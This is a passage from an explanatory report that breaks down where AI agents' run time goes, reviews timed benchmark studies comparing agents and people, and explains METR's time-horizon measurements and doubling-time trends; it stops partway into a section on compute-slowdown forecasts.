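# How far hardware, algorithmic and architectural progress will shorten the time AI agents need for tasks

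## What the time an AI agent needs consists of

An AI agent is a program that works through a task in many steps, with a language model choosing each step. To fix a bug, for instance, it searches the code for the relevant files, reads them, changes some lines and runs the tests. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled close to a million agent actions by the company's Claude models, and nearly half were for software engineering. Each of the other uses, such as customer service, sales and finance, accounted for a few percent at most.

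A job that would fill a person's working day may take an agent minutes or hours. This time falls when chips get faster or models need less text to reach an answer, and rises when the tests the agent has to run get slower. How far it can fall therefore depends on whether generating text or running tests takes up most of it.

### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the basic cycle of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness, the software around the model, sends the model a text containing the user's request and a list of available tools. The model replies with either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request to run a specific command. If the reply is a tool call, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the text and sends the longer text back. This repeats until the model replies without a tool call, which can take hundreds of rounds.

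Models handle text in tokens, units of roughly three quarters of an English word. Each round has two phases, described in *SweetSpot* (2026), a study of language models' energy use. In prefill, the model processes the whole input in parallel. In decode, it writes its reply one token at a time, because each token depends on those before it. Each of these tokens requires one forward pass, a complete run of the model's computation.

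Much of what the model writes is reasoning. In *Agentic AI Workload Characterization*, Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (2026) ran two freely downloadable models, Gemma and Qwen, inside Anthropic's Claude Code harness on five sets of test tasks. With reasoning switched on, it made up 29% to 68% of the tokens the models wrote. Most of the rest were tool calls or messages to the user.

Although the input grows with every round, reading it doesn't take most of the time, because the old text stays unchanged at the start of the new input and the server can reuse its earlier results (caching). In the runs of Yuan and colleagues, the cache covered 85% to 99.5% of the input, and reading took 1.4% to 9% of the model's time. This holds while the chips have memory to spare. With too many agents on one machine, the share of input found in the cache dropped from about 98% to between 16% and 26%, and the speed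 at which each agent got its text fell by up to two thirds.

### Task length, wall-clock time and computing work

People use "an eight-hour task" to mean quite different things, and the differences matter a good deal here.

Task length is the time a skilled person needs for a task, and it serves as a measure of difficulty. The best-known figures come from *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running series of measurements by METR, a research group that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts that it will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%. A January 2026 article for METR described it as the amount of serial human labour that an AI can replace at that rate. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, rather than as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them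 in an hour.

Wall-clock time is the time from when an agent is given its task to the end of its run. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) measured it with a timer outside the agent's sealed-off workspace, which the agent could neither see nor change. The timer started when the task arrived and stopped when the session ended. Task length and wall-clock time are only loosely linked. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks that the agents complete, largely because they take fewer actions. They often write code in one go and have less to look up. METR does not publish exact times because, it says, they vary greatly with the company serving the model and with the agent's setup.

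Total computing work is the number of arithmetic operations in the run. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025), a theoretical study from the research institute Epoch AI, uses the standard rule of two operations per token for each parameter (a number the model learns in training). A model with 70 billion parameters that writes 120,000 tokens thus performs about 17 quadrillion operations. Twenty copies of the model writing 6,000 tokens each in parallel perform the same number of operations but could finish in a twentieth of the time. Algorithmic efficiency describes how little of this work a system needs for a fixed level of performance. An efficiency gain shortens the run only if it reduces the number of tokens that must be written one after another or the time each of them takes.

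Serial speed, the number of tokens per second for a single request, also differs from throughput, the number for all requests together on given hardware. In Erdil's simplest case, a chip has to read every parameter from its memory for each forward pass, and its memory bandwidth (the bytes it can read per second) limits how quickly it can do so. The provider therefore serves many requests in the same pass. Raising the number of requests per pass, called the batch size, makes each token cheaper. Up to a certain point, a provider can double its throughput this way while each agent waits exactly as long as before.

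### Where the minutes go

For a single agent, the parts add up as follows:

**wall-clock time = tokens generated one after another ÷ serial speed + time to read inputs + tool time + waiting for people**

Tool time is the time the agent spends waiting for programs, tests, web pages or experiments. *Multi-Objective Scheduling of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Workflows in Cloud Computing* (2026) uses much the same sum: the delay before the first token, plus output tokens divided by tokens per second, plus, for every tool, the delay per call times the number of calls. The sum leaves out time spent waiting for people, which matters a lot in ordinary use. By default, Claude Code waits for the user to approve each action, and in Anthropic's data the most common reason it stopped on its own was to offer the user a choice between approaches.

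The identity has no separate term for fixed overhead. The harness took up to 9% of the total time in *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (2026). Starting the agent and its isolated workspace took 31% to 48% of the total in *AgentCgroup* (2026), a study of coding agents. Servers also have to check and route every request. Yu and Nathan (2026), in *Speeding up agentic workflows with WebSockets in the Responses API*, report that this overhead was easy to hide when OpenAI's models wrote about 65 tokens per second, but became a bottleneck when the company prepared a model that writes about 1,000. All of this fixed overhead can be counted as tool time, since faster text generation doesn't reduce it.

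Hardware, algorithms and architecture affect different parts of the time an agent needs. "Algorithms" here covers training methods and the software that runs the model, and "architecture" means the layout of the model's own computation.

| Term | Hardware | Algorithms | Architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens in sequence | No direct effect | Training that reaches an answer in fewer tokens; splitting work among agents | No direct effect |
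| Serial speed | Faster memory; faster links between chips | Guessing several tokens cheaply and checking them in one forward pass | Fewer parameters to read per token; fewer steps that must wait for each other |
| Reading inputs | More arithmetic per second; room for a larger cache | Better caching | Cheaper handling of long inputs |
| Tool time | Faster ordinary processors and networks | Fewer calls; calls that overlap with text generation | No direct effect |
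| Waiting for people | No effect | Fewer needless questions and fewer mistakes to correct | No effect |

Google's PaLM models, for example, run two parts of each layer side by side, whereas most models run them one after the other. By Erdil's count, this architectural change can cut the number of sequential exchanges between chips from four per layer to two.

### A worked example

In an invented example, an agent writes 120,000 tokens in sequence at 50 tokens per second, which takes 2,400 seconds, or 40 minutes. Its tools take another 20 minutes, so the run lasts 60 minutes, not counting time spent reading input or waiting for people.

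Now suppose text generation becomes ten times faster. The 40 minutes of generation shrink to 4, but the tools still take 20, so the run takes 24 minutes instead of 60, making the agent 2.5 times faster. If the developers then also halve the number of tokens, generation falls from 4 minutes to 2 and the run from 24 to 22, making it about 8% shorter. Halving the tokens before the speed-up would have saved 20 minutes instead of 2.

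Tools could plausibly account for one third of the time an agent needs. *SPORK* (Bai, Lv and colleagues, 2026) measured shares of 16% to 37% in three kinds of work with one mid-sized model, though the share varies widely with the kind of work.

The example is too pessimistic in holding tool time fixed while the tokens halve, because an agent that reasons better may also make fewer tool calls. If the calls halved too, the last step would bring the run down to 12 minutes. Real runs seem to fall between these two cases. *Second Thought* (2026) tests a method that lets a model keep reasoning while its tools run, which took 15% of the tokens off the main chain. In a controlled replay, generation time fell by 13.4%, from 168.7 to 146.1 seconds. The agent needed 53 rounds instead of 56, with the same tool time per round, so tool time fell by only 6%. The median run went from 256.9 to 229.0 seconds,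 a saving of 10.9%.

### Working in parallel

An agent can also hand parts of its task to subagents that run at the same time. The first term of the identity then counts only the tokens on the critical path, the longest chain of steps that have to wait for each other. In the invented example, suppose a lead agent writes 30,000 of the 120,000 tokens and divides the other 90,000 equally among nine subagents. The chain is now 30,000 plus 10,000 tokens, a third of what it was. If one subagent gets stuck and needs 40,000 tokens, the chain is 70,000 tokens long, even if the other eight finish early. *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026), which trains a model to divide up research questions, likewise notes that launching more subagents does not help when one branch is much longer than the rest. More subagents also do not shorten the lead agent's own part, which stays sequential in the analysis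 of *PARSER* (2026), a system that splits long documents among subagents.

Dividing a task among agents that work in parallel can save a lot of time when the task divides well. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) reports that three to five subagents, each using several tools at once, cut the time for complex research questions by up to 90%. This is the company's figure for its own product, on the questions that suited it best. Multi-agent systems also used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, compared with about 4 times for single agents. Anthropic added that most coding tasks have fewer parts that can run in parallel than research does.

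Part of the reason is that parallel workers lack each other's knowledge. A single agent explores a code base once and remembers what it found, whereas parallel workers each have to explore it again, which *SquidAgent* (2026) calls re-exploration. Another part is that tool calls often depend on the results of earlier ones. Bai and colleagues report that only 15% to 25% of tool calls could run alongside the previous call in two common test sets, one of web questions and one of software bugs.

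*SwarmBench* (2026) measures the benefit of parallel work by dividing the total time spent in model and tool calls by the wall-clock time. This ratio can overstate the benefit, because subagents that repeat each other's work raise it without finishing the task sooner.

### Why a faster system may run longer

Faster systems will not necessarily make runs shorter, because developers can use the extra speed for other things, most directly for more reasoning. OpenAI's *API deployment checklist* lists five levels of effort for GPT-5.5, from "none" to "xhigh", and notes that lower effort is faster and uses fewer reasoning tokens. In the invented example, a developer with the tenfold speed-up could keep the run at 60 minutes and let the model write 1.2 million tokens instead of 120,000. If the extra tokens let the model succeed at a hard task it would otherwise fail, that is probably better than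 a shorter run.

Users can also ask for a long run. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko told agents how long to work, giving each task three different durations. When the requested duration was 16 times longer, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran 12.1 times longer on the same task, and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 only 1.9 times longer. Fable mostly stopped when it had finished, except on open-ended work such as optimisation, where there is always more to improve and its running time followed the request much more closely. In 14 of 158 reviewed Astra runs, the agent appeared to finish and then sat idle. Clock time in such cases is a very poor measure of the system's speed.

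In everyday use, all these influences act at once. Anthropic tracked how long Claude Code works before it stops, and between late September 2025 and early January 2026 the longest 0.1% of stretches grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. The median stayed at around 45 seconds. As the company points out, more capable models and parallel subagents shorten these times, while more ambitious tasks lengthen them. Because the data combine these effects, we can't tell from them whether any given task came to take more or less time.

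Discussions of agent speed often confuse how fast an agent will do a fixed task at a fixed quality with how long typical runs will last, which depends on the tasks people choose to delegate. The time for a fixed task can fall tenfold while typical runs grow from minutes to hours. To measure the change in fixed-task time, someone has to time an older and a newer system on the same task, whereas usage logs record how long typical runs last.

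## Timed runs: how long agents take today

METR's rule of thumb is that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks the agents complete. If "several" means three to six, an agent takes 20 to 40 minutes to complete a task that takes a person two hours. Many agents take fewer actions than software engineers and write code much faster. METR gives no exact times, but other groups have published theirs since 2025, and most of the runs they timed lasted minutes.

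### Runs without a time limit

The widest set of timings comes from AgentTime, for which Ofengenden and Andriushchenko assembled 222 tasks from 18 benchmarks, including exam questions, programming, slide editing, desktop work and the replication of research papers. They removed the benchmarks' time limits, gave each task to three agents without saying how long to work, and let each agent decide when it was done. The median run took 13 minutes for Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, 10 minutes for GPT-6 Astra in Codex, and 6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, also in Codex.

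These medians depend heavily on the mix of tasks. Nearly a quarter of the suite (52 tasks) is single exam questions, and only four are projects big enough for requests of 30 or 60 hours.

The appendix lists Fable's individual runs on 34 of the tasks, which allows a rough breakdown by benchmark. Each task has up to three runs with different requested durations, but the requests had little effect on these tasks. When asked to run 16 times as long, Fable ran about 1.1 times as long on the exam questions and 1.4 times as long on the other tasks. The times below should therefore be fairly close to what Fable would have taken without a requested duration.

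| Benchmark | Kind of work | Runs | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 27 | 1.5 min | 0.5–22 min |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert-level academic questions | 27 | 2.8 min | 1–24 min |
| TUA-Bench | General tasks in a terminal | 12 | 6.2 min | 1–22 min |
| WildClawBench | Assistant tasks, such as negotiating a meeting | 12 | 10.1 min | 7–38 min |
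| PPTArena | Editing PowerPoint slides | 11 | 11.5 min | 7–23 min |
| Terminal-Bench | Hard command-line tasks | 12 | 15.2 min | 9–35 min |

Each of the last four rows is based on four tasks, so the order of those rows means little. The difference between questions and multi-step work is clearer.

In the runs with requested durations, asking agents to work about 16 times as long usually didn't improve the score. Depending on the agent, the score rose on 23% to 25% of tasks and stayed the same on nearly two thirds. This result is most informative for Astra, which followed the requests most closely. On most tasks, it got the same score in about a twelfth of the time.

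This is partly because many scores had little room to move. The agents answered 86% to 96% of the GPQA questions correctly across all durations, while Fable failed all 36 of its runs on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research. More time does help on some tasks. On one desktop task, Fable scored 36% when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100% when asked to work for 60. Still, much of the time agents now take seems unnecessary, and an agent that stopped at the right point might save as much time as one running on a faster chip.

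Agents don't predict their own run times well. Each of the three had a median forecast of 15 minutes, and Sol overestimated its time on 83% of tasks.

### Two agents on the same programs

Before building the full suite, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko compared two agents on ProgramBench, where an agent has to rebuild a program using only the compiled version and its documentation. Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code took 85 minutes on average, with runs from 10 to 177 minutes, and its programs passed 65.1% of the tests. GPT-5.5 in Codex took 17.5 minutes on average, with runs from 5 to 38 minutes, and its programs passed 60.5%.

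Opus thus took 85 ÷ 17.5 = 4.9 times as long. It also generated text more slowly. Artificial Analysis, which measures the speed of served models, recorded about 62 tokens per second for Opus 4.8 and about 81 for GPT-5.5, a ratio of 1.3. Even if the agents had spent all their time generating text, this difference in speed would explain only a factor of 1.3, and Opus would still have needed 65 minutes at GPT-5.5's speed. Something else has to explain the remaining factor of 4.9 ÷ 1.3 = 3.7.

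The amount of text may explain the difference. At these speeds, an agent could generate up to 316,000 tokens in 85 minutes and up to 85,000 in 17.5 minutes. The comparison is loose, though. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko point out that the models, harnesses and servers all differed, and the runs may not have reached the speeds that Artificial Analysis measured.

A later test used the same model, Fable 5.1, in both harnesses. On the same exam questions, it generated about 80 tokens per second in each, but its median run had 1.6 times as many tokens in Codex as in Claude Code. Over questions and longer tasks together, its runs took a median of 1.7 times as long in Codex. The extra text didn't help, as Fable got 43 of 54 question runs right in Codex and 48 in Claude Code.

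Longer runs can be worth the extra time, however. Among newer models on ProgramBench, Opus 5 ran for a median of 93 minutes and scored 96.8%, while Sol usually stopped after about half an hour and scored 82.0%. Comparing run times alone would make Sol look about three times faster, even though it completed less of the work.

### Desktop tasks on identical machines

*cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) timed many agents on identical virtual machines, because differences between machines can distort timings. The agents look at screenshots and operate a desktop by mouse and keyboard. Timing starts when the agent gets its instruction and ends when it stops, so it excludes setting up the machine and the agent.

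On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort averaged 90 seconds per task and scored 90.8%. Across five repetitions, the time had a standard deviation of about 2 seconds. On the longer tasks of OSWorld 2.0, Astra at high effort took 914 seconds (about 15 minutes) per task and scored 75.0%. Kimi K3, a freely downloadable model, matched Astra's score on OSWorld but took 4.4 times as long per task.

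According to Aggarwal and colleagues, the fast agents finish sooner because they generate fewer tokens, not because they generate each token faster. Claude Sonnet 5 at high effort got the same score as Astra at medium effort, but it generated 3.5 times as many tokens and took 141 seconds, compared with Astra's 90. Claude Opus 5 at low effort finished slightly ahead of Astra, at 86 seconds, but it would fall behind if both models generated tokens at the same rate.

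Too little reasoning can also slow an agent down. Gemini 3 Flash Preview took 492 seconds per OSWorld task at low effort and only 268 at medium. It wrote far fewer tokens at low effort (1,598 instead of 4,125), but it needed 56 steps instead of 32.5 because it kept repeating actions that didn't work. Each step took about as long at low effort (8.8 seconds) as at medium (8.2), so most of the extra time came from the extra steps. With the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash, however, low effort was faster, and medium effort nearly doubled the time from 127 to 250 seconds while the score stayed at 91.6%.

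Agents can also save steps by giving several mouse and keyboard actions in one response. When Aggarwal and colleagues allowed Astra only one action per response, its score at the highest effort setting stayed the same, but its time rose from 127 to 183 seconds.

Speeding up the computer instead of the model doesn't necessarily make runs faster today. It normally takes 2 to 3 seconds from an agent's action to the next screenshot, and Aggarwal and colleagues cut this to between 2 and 28 milliseconds. For Astra at low effort, the computer's share of a task fell from 12.7 seconds to 0.3. All else equal, the average run should have dropped from 89.5 seconds to about 77, but it rose to 99 because screenshots now often arrived before the program had updated its window. In one run, Astra opened a "Save As" dialog, got a screenshot without the dialog, and requested another 5.8 seconds later. A pause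 of a tenth of a second would have been enough. Training on fast machines could probably fix this.

### When thinking time counts against the agent

In most tests, the environment pauses while the model thinks. *ARE* (2025), from Meta Superintelligence Labs, introduced the Gaia2 benchmark, in which the agent works on a simulated smartphone where the clock keeps running and messages keep arriving as it thinks. One group of 160 scenarios depends on timing. For example, the agent has to message colleagues about who will order a cab, and order one itself if nobody has replied after three minutes. None of these scenarios lasts longer than five minutes.

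The Meta team ran the timed scenarios in two modes. In the normal mode, the simulated clock advances by the time the model took to generate its response. In the "instant" mode, every action takes one second, however long the response took. Claude 4 Sonnet solved 8.2% of the scenarios in the normal mode and 26.7% in the instant mode. GPT-5 at high reasoning effort solved more than Claude in the instant mode (34.4%) but none in the normal mode, because it took too long to respond.

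As GPT-5's reasoning effort increased from minimal to low to high, its average score across Gaia2 rose from 18.2% to 34.6% to 42.1%, but its score on the timed scenarios fell from 5.2% to 2.3% to 0%. Generation speed wasn't the only obstacle. Even in the instant mode, GPT-5 failed about two thirds of the timed scenarios, and some of those scenarios require several actions at almost the same moment, which the test's harness can't carry out.

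These models are now more than a year old. More recent studies have tested agents in negotiations with a deadline and in tool use with time budgets of a few seconds. AgentTime also has evidence that some newer models can keep their thinking short on request. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked for 75 seconds of work on each of 18 hard exam questions, Astra in Codex finished every one in 1.3 to 1.7 minutes, even at maximum reasoning effort. Fable in Claude Code took between 1 and almost 9 minutes. Answering an exam question is much simpler than watching a phone, so we can't infer from Astra's result how it would do on Gaia2. But a model that can shorten its reasoning to fit a deadline could avoid GPT-5's problem even without faster generation.

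### People and agents on the same tasks

METR's rule of thumb covers software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. A few studies have timed both people and agents on other work, and their results differ on who is faster.

The largest speed advantage for agents comes from *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), which compares them with human workers across a range of occupations. On tasks that both completed, agents took 88.3% less time, making them about 8.5 times faster. They also took 96.4% fewer actions, or about one for every 28 human actions. These figures imply that each agent action took roughly three times as long as a human one, so the agents were faster only because they took fewer actions.

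On live websites, by contrast, agents took longer than people. In *ClawBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 153 everyday errands, such as ordering food or applying for a job, and had people do the same errands in the same recording setup. The median human run took 266 seconds. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most successful model, had a median of 593 seconds over all its runs and 698 seconds over its successful runs, 2.6 times the human median. The other models' successful runs had medians between 313 and 1,089 seconds.

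The number of steps probably explains much of the difference between these two studies. An agent can write a whole program in one go, but it has to work through a website meant for people page by page. Sonnet's median run had 61 tool calls, or one about every 10 seconds, close to the 8 to 9 seconds per step in the Gemini runs of Aggarwal and colleagues. A person clicks and types faster than that. Some websites also have checks designed to keep out automated browsers, which stopped 8 of the runs in a sample of 26 failed Sonnet runs.

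For longer desktop work, two separate sources allow a rough comparison. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) groups its tasks by how long a skilled user would need: under 30 minutes, 30 minutes to 2 hours, or more than 2 hours. Aggarwal and colleagues measured an average of 15 minutes for Astra on most of these tasks. If that average held for the middle group, Astra would be two to eight times faster than a person on those tasks. The human and agent times aren't matched task by task, though, since the 15 minutes is an average over all three groups and includes tasks that Astra didn't fully solve.

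Agents' speed advantage over people may grow with the length of the task. In *OSWorld 2.0*, agents used only modestly more steps on tasks that take people longer. The share of tasks needing 301 to 450 steps rose from 18.9% in the shortest group to 42.9% in the longest, while the human time rose at least fourfold. If each step takes about the same time regardless of task length, agents' time grows more slowly than people's, although a cap on the number of steps would produce a similar pattern.

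Agents were slower than people on web errands of about four minutes and appear to be several times faster on software and desktop tasks of half an hour or more. The short tasks also involved the most clicking, so we can't tell how much of the difference is due to task length. The models' own guesses follow the same pattern. In the AgentTime experiments, Fable 5 and Sol guessed that they would be no faster than a skilled person on short tasks and about ten times faster on the longest. The main exception was desktop work, where they guessed that people would be faster. These are only guesses, and the same models were poor at forecasting their own times.

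### What skews these comparisons

METR's rule of thumb covers only the tasks that agents complete, which leaves out many slow runs. In *BIABench* (2026), a benchmark of image analysis in biology, runs with a very poor result took a median of 21 minutes, compared with 10 minutes for runs that scored at least half the marks. The poor runs were slower for all six agents. Within any one task, however, the longest third of runs scored about as well as the shortest third. The slow failures therefore seem to come from harder tasks, so an average over successes alone mostly covers the easier ones.

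It also leaves out the time spent on failed runs. If an agent is four times faster than a person but succeeds only half the time, and a failed run takes as long as a successful one, it needs two runs on average for each success. That makes it only twice as fast as the person, before counting the time spent checking the results.

Counting every run is a problem too, because some agents give up early. GPT-5.4 had a median of 196 seconds on Zhang and colleagues' errands, well below the 266 seconds for humans, but it typically made only four tool calls and completed 6.5% of the tasks. GLM-5's failed runs, in contrast, had a median of 1,829 seconds, because many continued until the 30-minute limit.

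The human times are uncertain too. METR's contractors come to each task without background knowledge, as a new hire would, and someone who already knew the project would probably be quicker. But METR leaves out people's failed attempts, and including them would make the times longer. The people in Gaia2 were slower than every model, but they weren't experts, and they used the test software's interface instead of a real phone.

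METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) had no human runs to compare with, so it used a language model to estimate how long the work of seven METR technical staff would have taken without AI. Its author had checked these estimates against only 34 known times, and thinks the resulting time savings are probably too high.

Agents take longer at higher reasoning effort. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko ran every agent at its maximum setting, which many users wouldn't choose for ordinary work. On OSWorld, Astra took 1.4 times as long at very high effort as at low effort and gained less than one point. Gemini 3.8 Flash took 2.7 times as long at high effort as at low. So AgentTime's medians are probably longer than typical settings would give, at least on the easier tasks. On harder tasks, the extra effort can be worth the time. On OSWorld 2.0,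 going from medium to high effort gained Astra 7.8 points and took 10% more time.

All of these times also depend on how fast the provider was serving the model. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko used a mixture of subscriptions, direct access and a reseller, and Aggarwal and colleagues note that providers can change their speed at any time. The same agent could therefore be faster or slower if rerun a few months later. Delays from the provider can also affect what an agent achieves. When the Meta team tried Gaia2 in real time, scores fell, largely because providers limited how many requests the agents could send, so the agents acted too late.

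## How long a task agents can finish, and how that depends on compute

An agent's speed only matters if the agent can finish the task. METR's time horizon measures this ability by how long the tasks take people. It was 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. If it keeps growing, people will give agents jobs that would take a person weeks, and speed will matter much more than it does in ten-minute runs.

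### How METR measures a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks. The shortest tasks, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take a person a few seconds. Writing a program that converts data from one format to another, after working out the rules from examples, takes about an hour. The longest tasks take up to 30 hours.

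METR first paid skilled professionals to do the tasks and timed them. It used more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. Researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that nobody had timed.

Agents then attempt each task eight times in the 2025 paper and six times in METR's later measurements. Each run counts as a success or a failure. If a task has a graded score, METR sets a pass mark that represents human performance.

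Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% success on very short tasks to near 0% on very long ones:

**log-odds of success = slope × (log of horizon − log of task length)**

The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. They are 0 at a success rate of 50% and about 1.39 at 80%. Fitting the curve gives the horizon and slope that best match the agent's results. When a task is as long as the horizon, the right-hand side is zero, so the predicted success rate is 50%. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve predicts a success rate of 80%.

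### A small example

Suppose three people finish an invented task in 1, 2 and 4 hours, and a fourth gives up. The geometric mean of the three successes is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, which is 2, so this is a two-hour task. An agent attempts it ten times, along with a shorter task and a longer one:

| Task length | Successes in 10 runs | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 8 | 4 to 1 |
| 2 hours | 5 | 1 to 1 |
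| 8 hours | 2 | 1 to 4 |

The agent's odds of success fall by a factor of four each time the task gets four times longer. A curve with a slope of 1 (using natural logarithms) and a 50% horizon of 2 hours fits all three points exactly. The agent's 80% horizon is 30 minutes.

The 80% horizon depends heavily on the slope. With a slope of 0.5, the 50% horizon would still be 2 hours, but the 80% horizon would be 7.5 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to slopes of roughly 0.8 to 1.

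METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that an agent has a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task.

### Horizons and doubling times

Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists METR's estimates for several well-known models. Together with the values in the 2025 paper and METR's result for Claude Mythos Preview, they give this series:

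| Model | Released | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | about 40 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | about 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 3 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | about 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | spring 2026 | at least 16 hours |

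The values come from different versions of the test, and the choice of version can change a result considerably. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes in the first version and 3 hours 34 minutes in the second. METR (2026) introduced the second version, Time Horizon 1.1, in January 2026, expanding the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and increasing the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31.

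To get a doubling time, METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against the models' release dates. The result depends mostly on the starting year:

| Measurement | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 paper, models since 2019 | 207 days | 3.4-fold |
| Version 1.1, models since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Version 1.1, models since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
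| Version 1.1, models since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

The 207-day figure has a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. Later estimates are longer than 89 days. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute put the doubling time of METR's 80% horizon at 4.2 months, and in June Anthropic gave roughly four months, which means eightfold growth per year.

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in regularization, a technique that keeps a fitted curve from following the data too closely. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, but it can't explain much of the acceleration. At 89 days per doubling, the horizon doubled almost eight times between the start of 2024 and late 2025. Lowering the last horizon by 20% removes about a third of a doubling, which would raise the doubling time to roughly 93 days.

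Two re-analyses also suggest that the growth rate is more reliable than the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) accounted for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons changed much more. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3. It remains untested whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which would make the estimated lengths of those tasks too short and could also change the doubling time.

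Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped the assumption that tasks get steadily harder for AI as their length multiplies. Difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. A small improvement can therefore raise a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30, but going from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes a much larger one. This could have made growth look too fast while models' horizons were between 2 and 30 minutes, but o1 was already past that range at the end of 2024. Over the next 14 months, horizons grew from 40 minutes to 12 hours, doubling about every three and a half months, and that growth needs another explanation.

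### Long tasks are hard to measure

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. It needs both tasks that an agent solves and tasks that it fails to make a good estimate, and it is running out of tasks that agents fail. Its 95% confidence interval was 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, and about 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Lee reports that David Rein of METR urged readers to take warnings about this noise literally. METR also said its June 2026 figures for GPT-5.6 Sol were not robust.

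Data on how long people take is also weak for the long tasks. Hiring people for days at a time is expensive, so most of the longer tasks have only estimated times. One of the 2025 paper's main authors acknowledged in METR's January 2026 article that a consistent error in these estimates could make growth since 2025 look faster or slower than it was.

METR updated its tests in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that call for judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its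 staff found none of them useful.

### Clean tasks and real work

Unlike most work, METR's tasks are self-contained, and a program can check the result. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether the environment changes while the agent works. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on less messy ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both.

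Companies also train models on tasks that a program can check, so a benchmark made of such tasks may overstate how capable they are. Horizons vary widely between kinds of work. METR found them similar for mathematics and software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight.

The measured length of a task also depends on who is timed doing it. On a small set of METR's own software problems, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The agents' success rates matched those predicted from the contractors' times but were lower than those predicted from the maintainers' times. A 12-hour horizon might therefore correspond to between 40 minutes and 2.4 hours of work by someone who knows the project.

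Agents' time horizons can be far shorter on real work than METR's trend suggests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from inside AI companies to calculate 80% horizons of about 16 minutes for research work at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolating METR's trend with a general index of AI capability gives horizons 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. The difference between contractors and insiders could explain a factor of 5 to 18, which leaves a factor of about 2 to 8 for messier tasks and other causes.

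Naam also argues that horizons on real work are growing much more slowly than the benchmark trend. That is true at 80% reliability, but probably not at 50%. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reported how often its agents completed real research tasks on their own:

| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

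Fitting METR's curve to these percentages gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling time of five months. The 80% horizon rises only from 13 to 16 minutes because the curve became flatter. This is a rough calculation from two data points for each month, and the 80% values lie far outside the range OpenAI reported. Still, it helps explain how OpenAI's agents got much better at long tasks without becoming dependable on short ones.

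The overall curve may be flat partly because it combines easy kinds of work with kinds that remain hard whatever their length. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for serving models.

### Why compute might set the pace

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, asked what would happen if AI companies could no longer expand their computing power as quickly as before. Their model has two equations. The first makes the horizon depend on how much computation goes into training and how well the algorithms use it:

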